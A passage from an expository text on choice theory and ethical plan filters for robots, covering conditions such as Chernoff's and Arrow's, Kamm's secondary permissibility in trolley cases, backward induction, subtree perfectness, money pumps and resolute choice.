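Bossert and Suzumura doubt that Baigent and Gaertner's rule captures politeness more generally. If the basket holds one apple and one orange, and the guest prefers apples, the rule requires her to take the orange. But this isn't polite if everyone else at the table prefers oranges. Politeness depends on what the others want, which the guest's own ranking may not reflect.

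Xu also discusses a norm of protest, again based on an example from Sen. Someone reads the government's newspaper when several papers are available, but refuses to read it after the government bans the others. As a rule about what she may read, this has the same form as the last apple. But she is objecting to the ban, so she would have no reason to refuse if the other papers had sold out, even though her menu would be the same. A filter that receives only a menu cannot implement this norm, because the norm also depends on why the other papers are missing.

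### Conditions relative to a norm

Bossert and Suzumura try to reconcile such norms with the usual theory of choice. They represent a norm as a list N of pairs (X, p), each of which forbids plan p on menu X. Call the plans in X that the norm doesn't forbid there *admissible*, and write A(X) for the set of them. The norm must leave at least one admissible plan on every menu. A choice function C is then rational relative to N if there is some relation "at least as good as" such that

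C(X) = {p ∈ A(X) : p is at least as good as every q ∈ A(X)}.

A chosen plan must be at least as good as the other admissible plans, but it may be worse than a forbidden one. In the apple example, the norm contains a single pair, which forbids apple 1 when the only other option is taking nothing. A guest who ranks apple 1 first will then choose as Sen describes. If there is one apple, the guest takes nothing, because that is the only admissible option. If there are two, all three options are admissible, so the guest takes apple 1.

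Bossert and Suzumura also show how to test for this kind of rationality when we know the norm and the choices. The agent *reveals* p to be at least as good as q if it chooses p from some menu on which q is admissible. Some relation explains the choices if and only if, from every menu X, the agent chooses every admissible plan that it has revealed to be at least as good as all the admissible plans on X. To test whether a complete ranking explains the choices, we apply the same condition but also count indirect comparisons. If the agent reveals p to be at least as good as q, and q to be at least as good as r, then p also counts as at least as good as r.

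We can restate the conditions on filters in the same spirit by comparing admissible plans instead of whole menus. Chernoff's condition becomes

if A(Y) ⊆ A(X), then C(X) ∩ A(Y) ⊆ C(Y).

Arrow's condition becomes

if A(Y) ⊆ A(X) and C(X) ∩ A(Y) ≠ ∅, then C(Y) = C(X) ∩ A(Y).

Any agent that picks the best admissible plans from a complete ranking meets both, because the ranking satisfies the original conditions on the sets A(X) and A(Y). The guest's choice of apple 1 from the larger menu no longer causes a violation, because apple 1 isn't admissible on the smaller menu.

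These weaker conditions don't make it safe to delete plans. The guarded-route filter from the discussion of cut meets them, since it picks the cheapest route that its norm allows. When the planner deletes the shielded route, the unshielded one becomes admissible. So A(Y) is not contained in A(X), and the restated conditions do not apply to the change.

A more basic difficulty is that every filter that always permits at least one plan is rational relative to some norm. Suppose the norm forbids exactly the plans that the filter rejects on each menu, and all plans are equally good. The filter then returns the best admissible plans. This is true even of the absurd filter described earlier, which switched between the best and worst plan depending on whether the number of plans was even or odd. Bossert and Suzumura don't claim that every norm is desirable, but they place almost no restriction on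 what counts as a norm. Their test is therefore informative only if we have specified the norm independently of the filter's choices.

Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, examines the set of norms that could make a given choice function rational, and characterises the functions for which there is only one. The norm that forbids everything the agent doesn't choose always fits, so if only one norm fits, it must be that one. Finding a unique norm therefore doesn't explain the agent's choices, because that norm only restates them.

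### What the menu reveals

In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she accepts. If he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home, because she learns something about him from the offer of cocaine. Sen calls this the *epistemic value* of the menu.

Like the guest's choice of an apple, her choices violate Chernoff's condition, cut and Aizerman's condition. Suppose instead that a norm always permits her to stay at home, and permits her to go for tea unless cocaine is also on offer. This norm meets Chernoff's condition and cut, but violates Aizerman's condition because removing the rejected option, cocaine, makes tea permissible. It also violates Sen's and Arrow's conditions, because she may either stay at home or go for tea when cocaine is not on offer, but may only stay at home when it is.

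Bossert and Suzumura explain her choices without supposing that her preferences change. She ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as follows:

- having tea in a home without cocaine
- staying at home
- having tea in a home where people use cocaine
- taking cocaine

Suppose she values tea with an acquaintance who has no cocaine at 10, staying at home at 6, and tea with one who has cocaine at 0. If her acquaintance offers only tea, she is 90 per cent confident that there is no cocaine, so going has an expected value of 9 and she accepts. If the acquaintance also offers cocaine, she knows there is some, so the expected value of going for tea falls to 0 and she stays at home.

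Such cases don't count against the conditions, because the agent knows more when it faces the larger menu. To test whether a norm depends on the menu itself, we can keep the agent's information the same and change only what it can do. If the acquaintance says he has just run out of cocaine, the larger menu shrinks to the smaller one, but she still stays at home.

An artificial agent can handle such cases as in the guarded-route example, by storing what it learns from the menu as a fact about the world. Once it has recorded that the acquaintance keeps cocaine, tea stays forbidden even if the planner deletes the cocaine from the menu.

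With human subjects, it is harder to tell whether the menu or the information matters. *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (Hashidate and Yoshihara, 2020, since revised) discusses a 2025 experiment by Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu. Each of the 104 subjects divided ten dollars between themselves and someone else by assigning a probability to each division on a menu. One of the four menus contained keeping everything, splitting equally and giving everything away, and each of the others contained two of these.

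For 42 per cent of the subjects, adding an option made an existing one more likely to be chosen. This violates *regularity*, which is a counterpart, for random choice, of Chernoff's condition. Hashidate and Yoshihara suggest that the most generous option sets a standard for the whole menu. In an illustration of their model, adding the option of giving everything away raises the probability of an equal split from 0.285 to 0.322, although few people take the new option.

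This is consistent with a norm that depends on which options are available, but subjects may also have inferred something from the new option about what the experimenters expected. Either way, the results describe what people do and don't show that keeping the money becomes less permissible when it is possible to give all of it away.

### Injuring someone instead of killing him

The philosopher Frances Kamm described a stronger counterexample, in which the agent's information doesn't change. Pummer (2022), in *Contrastive consent and secondary permissibility*, presents it with a runaway trolley that will kill five people. The agent may be able to save them in two ways:

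- **Turn**: divert the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one man.
- **Hurl**: throw the same man at the trolley, which stops it but leaves him paralysed.

Many people think it is permissible to turn the trolley if that is the only way to save the five, because the man's death is a side effect. They think it is wrong to hurl him if that is the only way, because this uses him as a means. But if both are possible, it seems permissible to hurl him and wrong to turn the trolley, since hurling him would paralyse him rather than kill him, which he would surely prefer. Kamm calls hurling him *secondarily permissible*, meaning that it is permissible as a substitute for something worse for him that the agent could otherwise permissibly do.

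If we assume that the agent may always do nothing, the verdicts are:

| Menu | Permitted |
|---|---|
| {nothing, turn} | nothing, turn |
| {nothing, hurl} | nothing |
| {nothing, turn, hurl} | nothing, hurl |

These verdicts violate Chernoff's condition, because the filter permits *hurl* on the full menu but not on {nothing, hurl}. They also violate cut, because removing *turn*, which the filter rejects on the full menu, changes the verdict on *hurl*. They violate even idempotence, because the first pass permits *nothing* and *hurl* but the second permits only *nothing*. The all-or-nothing case violated Sen's and Arrow's conditions but satisfied these three.

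Someone could claim that *turn* remains permissible on the full menu. The filter would then reject nothing there, so cut and idempotence would still be satisfied, but Chernoff's condition would still fail. Pummer observes that Kamm's wording suggests this view, since she describes hurling as a substitute for what the agent "may permissibly do". He finds the view implausible because turning would do the man more harm than hurling would, for the same benefit.

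### The dispute over secondary permissibility

The philosopher Peter Graham found a counterexample to the simple explanation that hurling is permissible because turning would have been permissible if hurling had been impossible. Suppose the agent can save the five by using a man as a means, either killing him or paralysing him. The man would consent to being killed if there were no other way to save them, but he does not consent to being paralysed. Killing him would therefore be permissible if it were the only way, but this does not make it permissible to paralyse him when both are possible.

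Pummer describes a more plausible account, also from Graham, that uses two requirements:

- **Proportionality**: the harm must not be too great for the good it achieves, with a stricter limit when the harm is a means than when it is a side effect.
- **Necessity**: there must be no less harmful way to achieve the same good, leaving aside any that Proportionality rules out.

Turning satisfies Proportionality, but hurling doesn't. However, the account includes an exception for a disproportionate harm if a proportionate alternative would achieve the same good and harm the same person more. When turning is also possible, hurling qualifies for this exception and counts as a less harmful way to save the five, so turning fails Necessity.

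Pummer thinks this account overlooks the man's right not to be used. On his view, hurling the man can be permissible only if he gives *contrastive consent*, meaning that he consents to being hurled *rather than* having the trolley turned onto him. He can do this while objecting to both. If he refuses, the filter never permits *hurl* and always permits *turn*, so it is a fixed standard and meets both Chernoff's condition and cut. If he consents, the filter permits the plans in the table and violates both conditions.

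Pummer also allows secondary permissibility without consent in some cases. Suppose that turning the trolley would save ten people but kill both A and B, while hurling A would save the ten and only paralyse A. It seems permissible to hurl A even if he refuses contrastive consent. Pummer explains this by saying that if the decision were up to A, he would have a duty to choose hurling over turning, since hurling would be no worse for him and would spare B.

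Graham (2023), in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*, replies that the man in the original case need not consent to anything. People don't ordinarily say that someone may do one of two forbidden things rather than the other. Graham thinks the agent could permissibly choose the lesser injury even if the man didn't care whether he was paralysed or killed. At most, the man could make that choice impermissible by actively preferring to have the trolley turned onto him. That preference would not always be enough, for example if hurling him would only break his arm.

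Graham also denies that harming someone as a means is worse in itself than harming someone as a side effect. Suppose two buttons would each save a stranger from a broken toe. One kills A as a side effect, and the other paralyses B as a means. Pressing either is wrong, but Graham thinks a conscientious person would rather press the second. He suggests that some ways of causing harm to save others may be permissible and others forbidden, even if the forbidden ways are no worse.

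The dispute affects how broad the exception is, but both sides accept that hurling can become permissible when turning is also possible. Utilitarianism avoids the problem by permitting *hurl* whenever it has the best outcome, even if the only alternative is to do nothing. A filter that permits turning but never hurling also avoids the problem, but it leads the agent to kill a man when it could save the same people by injuring him.

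Another response is to distrust the verdicts. *Frances Kamm and the Metaphysics of Morality* objects that almost nobody agrees with Kamm about some cases important to her argument, even among philosophers who share her general approach. It adds that surveys can challenge the reliability of a whole class of intuitions, and gives Peter Unger's four-option trolley case as an example. This is a reason for caution, but Pummer reports that most people find the verdicts in the table plausible, and Graham shares them.

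The examples in this section violate different conditions when we treat each as a filter for permissible plans:

| Norm | Effect of removing an option | Conditions violated |
|---|---|---|
| Don't take the last apple | without apple 2, apple 1 becomes forbidden | Chernoff, Arrow |
| Don't take the largest slice | without the large slice, the medium one becomes forbidden | idempotence, cut, Chernoff, Arrow |
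| Don't go for tea if there is cocaine | without the cocaine, tea becomes permissible | Aizerman, Sen, Arrow |
| Injure someone only to avoid killing him | without *turn*, *hurl* becomes forbidden | idempotence, cut, Chernoff, Sen, Arrow |

### Describing the plans differently

The standard reply to such counterexamples is that they describe the options too coarsely. Taking the last apple is a different act from taking one of two. If we list them as separate plans, politeness no longer forbids on the smaller menu a plan that it permits on the larger one, so Chernoff's condition holds.

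The reply works well for the apple because the two plans have different results, since one empties the basket and the other leaves an apple for somebody else. Suppose the basket holds a second apple that the robot can't reach. The robot's menu then contains only one apple, but taking it is polite because a taller guest can have the other. A filter that forbids emptying the basket correctly allows this, and it is a fixed standard. The norm depends on what is in the basket, and the menu is only a rough guide to that.

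Hurling the man is harder to redescribe, because it leaves him paralysed and the five alive whether or not the agent could have turned the trolley. To distinguish the two cases, we have to mention the alternative and list "hurling him when turning was possible" as a separate plan.

If a plan's description may always include the alternatives, the conditions no longer rule out any filter. We can replace each plan p on menu X with the pair (p, X), read as "doing p when the options are X". No pair then appears on two different menus, so there is nothing to compare under Chernoff's condition. No menu contains a smaller one either, so Cut and Aizerman's condition never apply. Even the filter that switches between the best and worst plan meets all three conditions.

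In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed a limit on redescribing outcomes to remove an apparent inconsistency in someone's preferences. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing to go would be cowardly. These preferences seem to form a cycle, which we can remove by distinguishing staying at home when he could have gone to Rome from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Broome allows us to treat these as different outcomes only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

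For ethical filters, the corresponding rule is that two descriptions count as different plans only if the difference could justify different moral verdicts. This rules out "evacuating when the menu has an even number of plans" as a separate plan, but, as Sen argued, we have to settle moral questions before we can say whether a filter is consistent. If Kamm is right, the possibility of turning the trolley justifies a different verdict on hurling, so hurling with that option available and hurling without it are different plans, and the filter doesn't violate Chernoff's condition. If she is wrong, they are the same plan, and the filter violates it.

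A designer can still protect a planner without settling how to count plans. Let O be the set of plans that the agent could actually carry out, and let P(O) be the plans that the norm permits when all of O is available. If the planner is working with a smaller menu X ⊆ O, the filter should return

S(X) = X ∩ P(O).

As long as O stays the same, this is a fixed standard, so it meets every condition except non-emptiness, however many plans the planner deletes. In the trolley case, the planner can delete *turn* after the filter rejects it, and *hurl* remains permissible. But if the track switch jams, *turn* is no longer in O, and the filter correctly forbids *hurl*.

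The same method works for the largest slice, and for the invitation to tea if the agent keeps its information about the acquaintance. The method requires the planner to know O, or at least the parts of O that affect the norm's verdicts. A planner that never discovers it could turn the trolley will forbid *hurl*, even though turning it is an option.

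## Choosing in stages: what a violation does to an agent that replans

So far the filter has evaluated a menu of complete plans once, before the agent acts. But a robot acts in stages, and its menu shrinks as it goes, because walking down one corridor rules out the others. Many robots also filter their remaining options along the way, and the conditions on filters then help determine whether later results agree with earlier ones.

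### Full plans and backward induction

A *decision tree* represents a problem of this kind. The agent chooses a branch at each *decision node*, an event outside its control determines the branch at each *chance node*, and every path ends in an outcome. A *full plan* specifies in advance what the agent will do at each decision node it may reach.

*Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) gives the example of someone going for a walk in the Lake District tomorrow. She can take a waterproof or leave it at home, and before deciding she can buy a newspaper with a weather forecast. This gives her six full plans. Two are without the newspaper and four are with it, because she can respond in two ways to each of two forecasts. A tree has over a billion full plans if every path through it has at least thirty decision nodes with two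 or more branches each.

*Backward induction* avoids comparing them all at once. It starts with the last decisions, discards the worse options there, and moves back one step with only the remaining options. Suppose the walker maximises expected value and the newspaper predicts rain with probability 0.6. If it predicts rain, taking the waterproof is worth 11.5 and leaving it is worth 9.5. If it predicts dry weather, the best option is to leave the waterproof, which is worth 17. That leaves one newspaper plan, worth 0.6 × 11.5 + 0.4 × 17 = 13.7 minus the price of the paper. Without the newspaper, taking the waterproof and leaving it are each worth 12.5, so she should buy the paper if it costs less than 1.2.

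When a filter permits several partial plans without giving them numbers, backward induction keeps them all and combines them with the earlier decisions. Huntley and Troffaes apply this to a walker who is unsure of the probabilities and rejects a plan only if another is better under every probability distribution she finds plausible. The same newspaper plan survives. She should buy the paper if it costs less than 0.58 and do without it if it costs more than 1.58. At prices in between, she may follow the newspaper plan, or she may skip the paper and either take the waterproof or leave it.

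In a tree without chance nodes, backward induction filters plans in batches, with each branch as a batch. For any path-independent filter, it therefore gives the same result as filtering all the plans at once. The delivery robot's filter was not path independent, so the layout of the town can change which routes it permits. Suppose the robot reaches the turning for the school road first and chooses between the canal and the high street later. At the later junction, the filter rejects the high street because the canal is safer and takes only eight minutes more. That leaves the canal and the school road for the first junction, and the filter permits both. If it had compared all three routes at once, it would have permitted only the canal.

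### Scones, cake and ice cream

Huntley and Troffaes (2011) study a stronger requirement in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*. Suppose a diner can take scones or go on to a second stage, where she chooses between cake and ice cream. She decides to refuse the scones and have ice cream. Her choice is *subtree perfect* if she would also choose ice cream when offered only cake and ice cream, but not if she would then choose cake or accept either.

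A filter is subtree perfect if what it permits from a node onward never depends on the larger tree around that node. To test this at a given node, we filter the full plans for the whole tree, keep the permitted plans that reach the node, and cut off everything before it. The result must match what we get by filtering the subtree that starts at the node by itself. The test applies only to nodes that at least one permitted plan reaches.

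In *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees*, Huntley and Troffaes (2012) show how the requirement can fail when the diner is unsure of her own tastes. She has two ways of scoring the options and accepts any option that comes top on either. If ice cream is the dish she is unsure about, the scores are:

| | First scoring | Second scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Scones | 2 | 2 |
| Cake | 1 | 1 |
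| Ice cream | 3 | −3 |

At the start, scones and ice cream are acceptable, but cake is not, because scones beat it on both scorings. Once she has refused the scones, cake ranks first on the second scoring. She may therefore refuse scones in order to have ice cream, reconsider, and end up with cake.

The maximal-plans filter can cause the same problem for the fire robot. Suppose the robot passes a panel where it can unlock the door to the fire. If it unlocks the door, it puts out the fire, but an employee gets hurt. If it walks on, it can evacuate the employees or break the door down. Breaking in leaves both an injury and a broken door. At the start, the filter permits unlocking the door or walking on to evacuate, but not breaking in. Once the robot has passed the panel, the filter, run again, permits both evacuating and breaking in, since neither plan's harms include the other's, so the robot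 may break down a door it could have unlocked.

### Matching the theorems to the conditions

Huntley and Troffaes prove which conditions on a filter are necessary and sufficient for subtree perfectness, and which are necessary and sufficient for backward induction to give the same result as filtering all the full plans together.

| Their condition | Name in choice theory | Subtree perfectness | Backward induction |
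|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Arrow's condition | required | not required |
| Insensitivity to omitting non-optimal options | outcast condition (cut and Aizerman) | follows from Arrow | required |
| Preservation of non-optimality | Chernoff's condition | follows from Arrow | required |
| Mixture | none of the seven | required | required in one direction |
| Conditioning | none of the seven | required | required in a weaker form |

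Together, the outcast condition and Chernoff's condition are equivalent to path independence. The conditioning property is a technical condition that requires the same verdict on two plans that can no longer lead to different outcomes.

The link with Arrow's condition is easy to see in a tree without chance nodes. Let X be the set of all full plans, Y the set of those that reach a given node, and S(X) the set of plans the filter permits from X. If a permitted plan reaches the node, S(X) ∩ Y is not empty, and subtree perfectness requires S(Y) = S(X) ∩ Y. This is Arrow's condition, which is equivalent to choosing by a complete ranking if the filter always permits something.

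Backward induction can succeed without it because a plan permitted at a later node can still be discarded when the induction reaches an earlier one. In the diner's case, backward induction keeps both cake and ice cream at the second stage, then discards the cake when the scones are added, which gives the correct result. As with batches, Chernoff's condition ensures that every partial plan belonging to a permitted full plan is kept, and the outcast condition ensures that discarding the others doesn't change the result.

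Huntley and Troffaes consider subtree perfectness desirable and are wary of abandoning it. They are less sure that the conditions for backward induction have any justification beyond practicality.

By their definition, a choice function must always select at least one option, so their theorems do not cover filters that produce dilemmas. For example, if one branch of a tree contains a dilemma for Harm Avoidance, backward induction discards the whole branch, and a worse plan on another branch may pass because nothing is left to compare it with.

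### When chance comes before the choice

The mixture condition concerns trees where a chance event comes first. Suppose the stairs in the burning building may collapse. If they do, an employee gets hurt whatever the robot does. If they hold, the robot can either evacuate first, and nobody gets hurt, or extinguish the fire first, and somebody does. Injury is the only harm on the list, and the filter evaluates each plan by the harms it *might* result in.

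Both full plans might leave someone injured, because the stairs might collapse, so the filter permits both. It does so even though one of the plans lets someone get hurt if the stairs hold. If the robot waits to choose until it knows that the stairs have held, the filter permits only evacuating first. This filter meets all seven choice conditions when the list contains a single harm, so those conditions don't guarantee that verdicts given in advance agree with later ones.

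Rules that rank plans by their worst case have similar problems. One such rule, Γ-maximin, finds each plan's lowest expected value under any plausible probability distribution and selects the plan with the highest such value. Huntley and Troffaes report that backward induction with this rule can select a plan inferior to another in the tree.

Expected value avoids the problem. If the stairs hold with probability P, the expected value of a full plan is

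P × (its value if they hold) + (1 − P) × (its value if they collapse).

The second term is the same for both plans, so the first determines which is better, as it would after the robot has seen that the stairs held. But if P is zero, the first term is zero too. Utilitarianism then permits full plans with any response, however bad, to an event that the agent considers impossible.

### A rejected route closes on the way

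The guarded-route robot's filter forbids the unshielded shortcut *a* while *c*, the shortcut with the lead case, is available. The robot then picks the fastest remaining route. If *a* takes 10 minutes, the corridor *b* takes 20 and *c* takes 30, the robot chooses *b*.

Three minutes later, another department takes the lead case, so *c* is no longer available and the robot runs its filter again. The filter no longer forbids *a*. Finishing *b* would take 17 more minutes, but turning back and taking *a* would take only 3 + 10 = 13, so the robot returns and carries the unshielded sample past the patients. After x minutes in the corridor, turning back is quicker if x + 10 < 20 − x, so the robot would turn back if *c* became unavailable at any time in the first five minutes.

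The robot learned only that it could no longer take a route it had already rejected. This is the same failure of cut as before, but storing the lead case's availability as a fact about the world no longer fixes it, because that fact has changed.

The better rule is to forbid *a* whenever an available route shields the sample or keeps it away from patients. The closure of *c* then makes no difference, because the corridor route, *b*, is still open. One could defend the robot by saying that carrying the sample unshielded is acceptable when no case is available, since a robot that never had a case would also take *a*. But this defence overlooks the corridor, which still protects the patients.

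Replanning can also change a verdict without removing any options. In the definitions by Limarga and colleagues, a filter's verdict depends on the present situation as well as the menu, and the situation may have changed by the next run. Suppose a robot has to break a window to rescue someone, and can mend it afterwards. At the start, No New Harm requires the robot to mend the window, since a broken window would be a new and avoidable harm. Once the window is broken, the harm is no longer new, so a second run permits the robot to leave it broken.

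Hedonism has the opposite problem. If the goodness of the situation is 5 now, 8 after the first step of a plan and 7 at the end, Hedonism permits the plan at the start but, after the first step, forbids the robot to finish it. A designer can prevent both failures by always comparing the final state with the situation in which the robot began. Utilitarianism and Harm Avoidance don't need this fix, because they compare only the final states of the available plans.

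The failures in these examples have different sources, and therefore different remedies:

| Example | Source | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The delivery robot may take the school road because the filter rejected the high street at a later junction | early pruning | filter the full plans together |
| The fire robot may break in after passing the panel | replanning, after its own choice has removed an option | keep to a plan permitted at the start |
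| The robot returns to *a* after another department takes the lead case | replanning, after the world has removed an option | keep to the plan, or use the better rule |
| The robot may leave the window broken | replanning, with a new starting point | keep the original starting point |
| The planner deletes *c* to save memory, and the filter then permits *a* | an incomplete menu | keep a record of what the robot can do |

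### Hammond's argument for a complete ranking

The economist Peter Hammond argued that consistent behaviour in decision trees requires much more than avoiding particular accidents. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, starts from rules of behaviour for decision trees and derives a ranking of the outcomes. For trees without chance nodes, the argument needs three premises:

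1. The agent has a rule for every tree, and the rule permits at least one branch at each decision node.
2. What the agent may do in part of a tree does not depend on the rest of the tree.
3. If two trees offer the same outcomes, the agent may bring about the same outcomes in both, whatever the order of the decisions.

By the third premise, we can write S(X) for the outcomes permitted in any tree that offers the set X. Let Y be a subset of X that contains at least one outcome in S(X). Now build a tree in which the first node has a separate branch for each outcome outside Y, and one more branch that leads to a second node offering all of Y. The whole tree offers X, so the agent may bring about exactly the outcomes in S(X). Some of these are in Y, so it may go to the second node. There, by the second premise, it may choose exactly the outcomes in S(Y). Therefore

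S(Y) = S(X) ∩ Y,

which is Arrow's condition. With the first premise, a complete ranking follows.

When Hammond adds chance nodes, the premises also imply the *independence axiom*, under which an outcome that two plans share does not affect the choice between them. If behaviour is also continuous, so that tiny changes in probability never cause reversals, the agent must maximise expected utility. Cubitt (1996), in *Rational Dynamic Choice and Expected Utility Theory*, shows that the arguments for the ranking and for independence use different requirements on choice over time, so one can accept either argument without the other. Hammond later wrote, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, that his earlier work could not treat events of probability zero satisfactorily.

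Hammond calls his approach consequentialist in a special sense. A consequentialist, as Hill (2020) describes it in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, ignores the history in the tree when deciding. Many moral views take history into account, such as whether the agent made a promise on the way to its present position. A defender of Hammond can count the broken promise as part of the outcome. But if outcomes may include everything about the agent's history, two trees with different decisions in them rarely offer the same outcomes, so the third premise has little force.

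The all-or-nothing case also conflicts with the premises. Suppose the observer comes to a fork in the collapsing building. One passage leads to a place where she can save both children but would lose her arms. The other leads to a place where she can either save only one child, also losing her arms, or do nothing. On Horton's verdicts, she may not choose to save only one while she can save both, but she may do nothing, so she may enter the second passage.

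If she may save one child once she is there, she can reach in two steps an outcome that she could not permissibly choose in one, and the third premise is false. If she may not, what she may do depends on the passage she didn't take, and the second premise is false. It seems better to say that she may, because it is hard to believe that she must let the remaining child die when she can no longer save both.

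### Money pumps

Another argument for the conditions is that an agent who breaks them can be exploited. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* summarises the usual version, in which anyone who notices that an agent violates the axioms of expected utility can turn it into a *money pump* that keeps paying and gains nothing.

The filter based on three moral theories permits only p from {p, q}, only q from {q, r} and only r from {p, r}. Suppose a robot using this filter intends to carry out q. Someone offers to let it switch from q to p, then from p to r, and then from r back to q, for a small fee each time. If the filter's verdicts stay the same when the permitted plan costs slightly more, the robot accepts every offer and ends up with its original plan, having paid three fees.

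The argument depends on the following premises:

1. The verdict on each pair survives a small fee.
2. The robot judges each offer as it arrives, without taking later offers into account.
3. It is a fault to end up with the original plan and less money.

The third premise is hard to deny, especially if the money belongs to someone else. The second describes a badly designed planner, and many people who reject the argument reject this premise. A robot that foresaw all three offers would compare keeping q with paying three times and ending up with q again, and would refuse the first offer.

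Even if we accept all the premises, they count only against cycles. The maximal-plans filter has no cycles, but it has gaps, so the fire robot could switch from *extinguish* to *evacuate* and then from *evacuate* to *break in and extinguish*. The filter permits each switch when it compares only the two plans involved, although the last plan is worse than the first. But it requires neither switch, so the robot can avoid the loss by keeping its current plan unless the filter rejects it.

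The guarded route shows that someone can exploit an agent without trading with it. If someone takes the lead case while the robot is three minutes down the corridor, the robot turns back. If they return the case two minutes later, the filter forbids *a* again and the robot turns round. By taking and returning the case at the right times, they could stop the sample from ever arriving.

### Keeping to the original plan

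The philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, in which an agent adopts a full plan and carries it out even if it would choose differently when starting afresh. In *Consequentialist constructions*, a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he notes that Hammond's framework closely parallels one defined by his own four conditions. Huntley and Troffaes explain two of them. *Dynamic consistency* requires the plans permitted at each node to be what remains of the plans permitted at the start. *Separability* requires them to be the plans that would be permitted if the tree began at that node. A resolute agent satisfies dynamic consistency but gives up separability.

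For a filter, the policy is simple. If X is the original menu and Y contains the plans that the robot can still carry out, a resolute robot may carry out any plan in

S(X) ∩ Y.

The fire robot that has passed the panel must evacuate, because at the start the filter rejected breaking in. The guarded-route robot stays in the corridor when *c* closes, since *b* is still available. Taking and returning the lead case has no effect on it.

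Huntley and Troffaes mention an alternative from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld for agents that can't rely on themselves to follow through on a plan. If an agent may choose any of several options at a later node, it treats that node as a chance node and assumes it knows nothing about which option it will take. The fire robot would then reason that walking past the panel might lead to fire damage, an injury or a broken door, whereas unlocking the door would lead only to an injury. The maximal-plans filter, applied to these possible harms, rejects walking past, so the robot must let an employee get hurt even though it could have evacuated everyone, because it might have changed its mind on the way.

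People can find it hard to stay resolute. Huntley and Troffaes suggest that one might accept a full plan chosen at the start only if the chooser cannot change her mind, for instance because she has instructed others to carry it out. A robot's designer is in roughly this position, because the program can store the permitted plans and ignore later runs of the filter.

But storing S(X) is enough only if nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a burst pipe blocks the corridor. None of the permitted plans remains, so the robot must filter again. To do this correctly, it needs to know why it rejected *a*. If the lead case is still available, it should take *c*. If the case has gone too, only *a* is left, and the designer has to decide whether the robot may take it or should wait for help. Huntley and Troffaes make a related point about new options that appear midway. An agent with subtree perfectness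 need only solve the part of the problem ahead of it, while other agents may have to consider the whole problem again. A resolute robot should therefore keep the original menu as well as S(X).

The robot also needs a rule for when to reconsider its plan. It should reconsider if it learns something new about that plan, such as that a group of patients has moved into the corridor, or if a better option appears. It has no reason to reconsider when a rejected route closes while a permitted one remains open.

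This rule doesn't cover the fork in the collapsing building, where nothing unexpected happens. The only originally permitted plan that goes through the second passage is to do nothing, so resolute choice would forbid a rescuer there to save the one child it can still reach. Keeping to the plan does little harm in the fire robot's case, because the robot can still evacuate everyone, but here a child dies. A designer who uses resolute choice should let the agent depart from its plan when the departure is better for others and was originally forbidden because of an option that no longer exists.
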